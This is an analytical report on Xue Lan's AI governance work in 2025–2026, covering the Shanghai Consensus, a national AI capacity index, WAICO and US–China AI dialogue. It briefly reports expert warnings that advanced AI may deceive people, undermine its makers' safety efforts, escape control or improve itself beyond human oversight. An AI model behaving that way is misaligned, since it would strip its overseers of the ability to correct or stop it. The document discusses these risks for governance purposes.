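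Concordia AI lists Xue among the notable participants but quotes no remarks by him. The session's main product was CAICT's commitments framework, which 22 companies had signed. The companies promise to test their models before release and to guard against misuse in high-risk settings. Xue has recommended this kind of self-regulation since 2024, but the framework has the weakness his report identified, since each company sets its own "realistic" baseline for risk. CAICT said it would follow up with disclosure and testing.

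Xue took his strongest position on safety that week by signing the Shanghai Consensus. The statement came out of the fourth International Dialogues on AI Safety, a meeting of Chinese and foreign scientists and policy experts held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July. Yao, Fu and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed it. The Shanghai Consensus warns that advanced AI may deceive people and escape their control, and that some existing systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' safety efforts. It calls for developers to give assurances of safety, for research into systems that are safe by design, and for red lines on AI behaviour that others can verify.

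The institute's summary of Xue's own report contains nothing as alarming. In 2024, too, the international text with Xue's name on it went further than the report he presented in Shanghai.

### The government's Action Plan

The conference had also released a 13-point plan for AI governance on 26 July. The official English text, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". The plan and Xue's report share most of their principles: AI should serve people, its benefits should reach poorer countries, and governance should include many kinds of participants.

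The plan is more detailed than the institute's summary of the report. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has the full list, which includes standards for energy and water efficiency, safety guidelines for open-source communities, and platforms through which countries could recognise one another's safety assessments. The plan also proposes sharing information about threats and building mechanisms for emergency response, both of which a security zone would need.

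The report adds an arrangement specifically for the major powers. The plan addresses "all parties", and its provisions specifically for the leading AI countries call for them to help developing ones. The plan does not propose how the leading countries should handle the dangers they pose to each other. It also leaves out agile governance and does not assess why earlier agreements achieved so little.

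Liang gave that assessment in August, in a column for Xinhua. He called the existing consensus "fragile, weakly binding, and uneven in implementation", almost the same three faults as in Xue's report, and presented the plan as the step from shared values to shared action. That description is generous because, as Concordia AI notes, the plan was issued in the conference's name rather than directly by the central government and identifies no government body to carry it out. By the institute's own standard, the plan was closer to consensus than to action, and Tsinghua I-AIIG used "From Consensus to Action" again as the title of its 2026 forum.

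## 2026: a capacity index, a safety workshop and an interview on loss of control

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. China had proposed the organization in 2025. The institute held its next forum two days after the signing. At the forum, Xue presented a way of scoring countries, and that evening he spoke on a similar subject at a closed workshop. He also gave People's Daily an interview in which he was unusually direct about AI escaping human control.

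He had already told a television interviewer that he saw the conference both as a place for countries to exchange ideas on managing AI risk and as a way for Chinese companies to meet foreign partners (Kankan News, 2026, *世界人工智能大会，将给世界带来什么？*).

### The forum of 18 July

Xue chaired the forum's high-level dialogue, whose guests included Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, and technology officials from two UN agencies. He began with his familiar point that AI is outpacing governance. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG, he argued that the main question is no longer whether to govern AI but how to do so in a practical and coordinated way. He cited the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which had opened in Geneva on 6 July, and the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The panel concluded that AI is improving faster than the world can measure or govern it, according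 to an account of a Geneva event at which Xue spoke (I-AIIG, 2026).

The question of whether to govern is less settled than Xue suggested. Governments that accept some rules still disagree about whether to add more.

The institute says "participants" called for international standards and for interoperability, meaning that different countries' rules and tests should work together, so any of the guests may have made these points. It counted more than 300 people in the room and over 150,000 online views, well below its figures for 2025, yet it describes the forum as its largest at WAIC so far.

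### The World AI Capacity Index

Xue then presented the consultation draft of the World AI Capacity Index. It defines a country's AI capacity as its ability to turn computing resources, data, talent and institutions into "sustained economic and societal value". By this definition, idle chips add nothing to a country's capacity, and a country that trains no large models could still do well if its clinics and schools made good use of models developed elsewhere.

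The index has six dimensions:

- knowledge creation;
- technology diffusion;
- value generation;
- strategic governance;
- regulatory capacity;
- adaptive learning.

The first three are mainly about developing and using AI, and the others about governing it. Adaptive learning sounds close to Xue's agile governance and presumably measures how readily a country revises its rules.

The emphasis on use fits what Xue said in June at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in China. According to *薛澜达沃斯警示* (TMTPost, 2026), he complained that people talk too much about competition between frontier models and overlook how slowly companies and universities adopt them. He compared pursuing speed alone to introducing cars without building roads or petrol stations, and asked governments to develop data centres, energy supplies and regulation together.

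The draft covers 92 countries, using data from several kinds of sources. The 2026 edition of an older index, launched at the conference the day before, covers only 46. Liu Yin (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, reports that the older index uses 41 indicators to score innovation and gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49, with the third country 20.5 points behind China. Xue's wider coverage is valuable because league tables often leave out poorer countries, but good data on those countries is likely to be the scarcest.

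According to the institute's summary, the draft's main findings are that AI capability differs greatly between countries and that AI is developing faster than governance in many of them. Regulatory institutions and participation in international standards are also unevenly distributed. The summary includes no national scores, weights or list of indicators.

The finding on standards has practical consequences. If a safety test for medical chatbots were written only for English and Chinese, a health ministry in Ethiopia could buy a system that passed and still not know whether it gives safe advice in Amharic. China, by contrast, is well represented in drafting standards. Liu reports that it led or joined the drafting of more than a quarter of AI-related international standards over the past three years. This figure may overstate Chinese influence because it counts taking part in drafting a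 standard the same as leading it.

### Scoring development and governance together

A joint framework shows where a country has neglected oversight. Tables that count papers, chips and investment raise a country's score for growth without lowering it for weak oversight. A joint framework also gives a country with no prospect of building a frontier model a reason to train competent regulators.

A single total can hide the imbalance that worries Xue. If one country scores 90 for development and 30 for governance, and another scores 60 for each, a simple average gives both 60. Multiplying each country's two scores and taking the square root gives 52 and 60. This penalises the unbalanced country, but the size of the penalty is a matter of judgement. Publishing the development and governance scores next to the total would avoid most of the problem.

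The finding that development outpaces governance is also hard to interpret, because the two have no common unit. If the researchers compared rankings, the result would be nearly automatic, since whenever some countries rank higher for development than for governance, others must rank lower. If they compared scores, the result would depend on what they required for full marks in development and in governance. The finding is plausible and agrees with the UN panel's conclusion, but covering 92 countries does not by itself make it strong.

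Defining capacity as the production of value also makes the benefits of some regulation hard to measure. Under this definition, regulation matters because it helps a country benefit from AI, which fits Xue's picture of innovation and governance as two wheels. But a regulator who blocks a profitable and dangerous system reduces measurable value today, and the accident this prevents will never appear in the statistics. The word "sustained" partly allows for this. Laws and agencies are also much easier to count than to evaluate, so a country could gain points by creating a regulator that does very little.

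Whoever designs such an index also decides what counts as good governance. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) describes another Chinese index at the same conference, which ranked China second in the world for AI governance, with praise for its balanced approach. That ranking may be fair, but it is a good reason for Xue's team to seek comments from outside China on their draft.

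### The evening workshop

CnAISDA organised that evening's workshop on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, and Xue's institute was one of four co-hosts. More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States and India, and science officials from foreign embassies.

I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) lists three keynote talks. Xue spoke on assessing national AI capability. Xu Wei, a Tsinghua computer scientist, spoke on safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model". The institute's account gives only the topics. Xue probably drew on the index he had presented earlier that day, but there is no sign that he proposed a way to test models.

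The three talks were about assessing different things. A benchmark tests an AI model, a maturity model usually grades an organisation's working practices, and a national assessment grades a country. Suppose an electricity company wants an AI model to manage part of its grid. A benchmark could show how often the model issues a forbidden command in a simulation. A maturity assessment could show whether its developer routinely investigates such failures. A national assessment could show whether any regulator can understand the results and order the company to disconnect the model. A high national score would not make the model safe, but a low one might mean that nobody would act on a bad test result.

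Andrew Yao, who opened the workshop, named three risks: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion". He said safety depends on open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce. Xue gave People's Daily a similar list, but his third category was much broader.

### The People's Daily interview

People's Daily published the press interview, conducted by Yang Qiaochu, at the end of July. In it, Xue mentioned having visited the exhibition the previous afternoon. Beijing Review's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) dates the conference to 17–20 July, so the interview must have taken place during the conference or just afterwards.

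In Pekingnology's translation, Xue divided AI risks into three kinds. The first is malicious use or misuse. The second, "the most concerning one", is losing control of AI. The third is systemic risk, meaning AI's effects on different parts of society. He said that the first two had already begun to appear, while the third was only just starting, because society had not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale.

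The third kind includes changes that no single failure or criminal causes. Xue discussed "cognitive offloading", in which people hand all their thinking to machines, and was fairly relaxed about it as long as they keep using their curiosity and creativity. He was firmer about wealth, which he said should not go exclusively to the companies behind AI. He also insisted that society cannot let the developers of large models push it along without having a say in the direction.

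Xue said Europeans and Americans are more anxious about AI than Chinese people are because Western societies went through the painful early stages of past industrial revolutions, whereas the technologies were already mature when they reached China. This time China is among the leaders. If he is right, some of the Chinese optimism may come from not yet having lived through those early stages, though he did not draw that conclusion himself.

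The conversation then turned to whether AI could be a partner, an idea that Craig Mundie had raised at the 2025 forum and that the 2026 conference had used in its theme. Xue said people often describe humans and AI as partners, with neither the master of the other. When Yang asked about control, Xue gave his own view that "humanity must retain ultimate control".

Xi had made a similar point to the conference. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he stressed keeping AI under human control at all times and opposed an overly broad use of "national security" in AI. Xue went further than Xinhua's summary of the speech by ranking loss of control as the greatest worry.

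It is not obvious how ultimate control would work with a partner that has no master. AI systems might make many everyday decisions while people keep the power to overrule or stop them. But that power does little good if people cannot tell when to use it, and this becomes harder to judge as AI systems do more of the work that people would need to check.

Xue then said there was growing concern that frontier models might already have entered a dangerous phase, and that more people in the industry were asking whether to "hit the pause button". When Yang asked whether a pause could work, Xue did not answer directly. He described the danger that AI might improve itself in a continuous cycle, without further help from human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it would eventually become. He agreed with Yang that this would take people out of the loop, and said the world must avoid that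 stage.

Xue says clearly what he wants to prevent, but he does not endorse a pause. His aim still seems to require some limit on development, because a stage that everyone must avoid needs a boundary and someone to enforce it. He did not repeat to People's Daily the 2024 *Science* paper's call for governments to be ready to halt development.

### WAICO and the United Nations

Xue called the idea that WAICO might replace the UN in some areas "a complete misconception". He argued that the UN has 193 members, the power to bring them together and enough legitimacy that a country ignoring its measures would face moral condemnation. But it often lacks a way to turn decisions into action, and he wants WAICO to help with that.

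Xue made the case more fully in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026), which a Shandong news outlet published on 8 October. He argued that global AI governance lacks a "middle layer" with both legitimacy and the ability to carry out decisions. In his account, the UN has legitimacy but is inefficient at carrying out decisions, the AI summits set agendas but bind nobody, and industry self-regulation is flexible but lacks public accountability. He called WAICO an important step towards filling the gap.

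Xue suggested that WAICO begin by developing a technical framework for countries to recognise one another's safety tests, a subject he considers relatively uncontroversial, and by offering large-scale training in the use of open-source models. WAICO's first specialist groups would work on preventing the use of AI to design weapons of mass destruction, protecting critical infrastructure from AI attacks, and preventing loss of control.

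He acknowledged that for his plan to work, the UN would have to decide how to recognise tests written by standards bodies, and governments would need a way to turn agreements between great powers into rules for everyone. He did not propose any such "interface rules", but wrote that without them, adding layers would only make governance more fragmented.

Outside observers are more concerned about whose interests WAICO serves. India's World describes Beijing as building institutions that it hopes will shape how the world governs, distributes and regulates AI, and sees the race over technology as having become a struggle over who writes the rules. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* calls WAICO "China-led" and presents it as part of a competition with the United States for influence. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, sees the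 conference itself as a pitch for China's approach to global governance.

Xue's article partly supports these critics. He too describes a contest over who defines the rules, and he praises China's strategic timing in offering more on safety while others offered less. The training he proposes would build on the worldwide popularity of Chinese open-source models, and he told People's Daily that helping other countries adopt AI could bring Chinese companies business. Yet he accuses unnamed countries of promoting their technology to poorer countries in the name of empowerment while making those countries dependent.

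A government can download an open model, modify it and keep running it after a political quarrel, so it is arguably less dependent than a customer renting a service from abroad. But it would still need chips, skilled staff and probably the next model.

WAICO's membership is a more immediate weakness. Xue counted eight new members in addition to the 29 founders, for a total of 37, about a fifth of the UN's membership. He also told People's Daily that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to build frontier large models. A scheme for recognising safety tests would therefore not cover many of the most capable systems unless the United States took part.

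### A different tone in Washington

Three months before the interview, Xue had joined a panel on Capitol Hill chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. The institute dates the panel to 30 April 2026. The other speakers were Max Tegmark of MIT, Zeng Yi of a Beijing institute for AI safety, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. According to I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), all four considered uncontrollable AI plausible if nobody acts, rather than distant science fiction.

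Xue's answers were calmer than this joint warning. In the transcript, I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he repeated his earlier points about fragmented institutions, slow governance and geopolitics. He described China's approach as agile governance, which avoids heavy punishment where a nudge may work, "except for clear danger to public interests". He also admitted the Chinese system "still has weaknesses and problems".

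Xue rejected the idea of an AI race between China and the United States. He argued that disruptive innovation might put companies from other countries in the lead, and that the real contest is between companies to provide better models with less risk to society. He wanted the two countries to cooperate on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols. His institute called this kind of cooperation "security zones" in 2025 and now calls it "safe zones".

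Xue sounded more worried about the technology in the People's Daily interview than he had with Sanders, and he was less even-handed about the two countries. He praised China's leadership and expected little from the United States. The questions explain part of the difference, since Sanders asked him how the countries could cooperate, while Yang asked him what had enabled China to lead. His remarks are compatible, because a person can want cooperation and expect little of it, but American listeners heard more about China's faults and less about its virtues than Chinese readers did.

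### The September talks between China and the United States

Pekingnology introduced the interview by saying that the US and Chinese governments were reportedly planning dedicated talks on AI safety for mid-September. They discussed AI that month, but as part of their trade negotiations. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that trade and AI were both on the agenda when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the countries had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

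Xi was visiting the United States that week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to hold another round of talks in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

In his October article, evidently written before Xi and Trump met, Xue predicted that a system for sharing information about frontier-model risks would come first. The forecast was close to what happened but not bold, since eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) had reported on 21 September that officials were discussing a channel for AI concerns.

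Xue's low expectations of Washington were partly right. Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. In November, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

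These agreements go further than seemed likely from Xue's July remark. The alert channel could help when an AI system causes an accident that affects more than one country, and exchanging test methods might eventually lead to the mutual recognition he wants. Neither would stop a company from building the self-improving AI he warned about.
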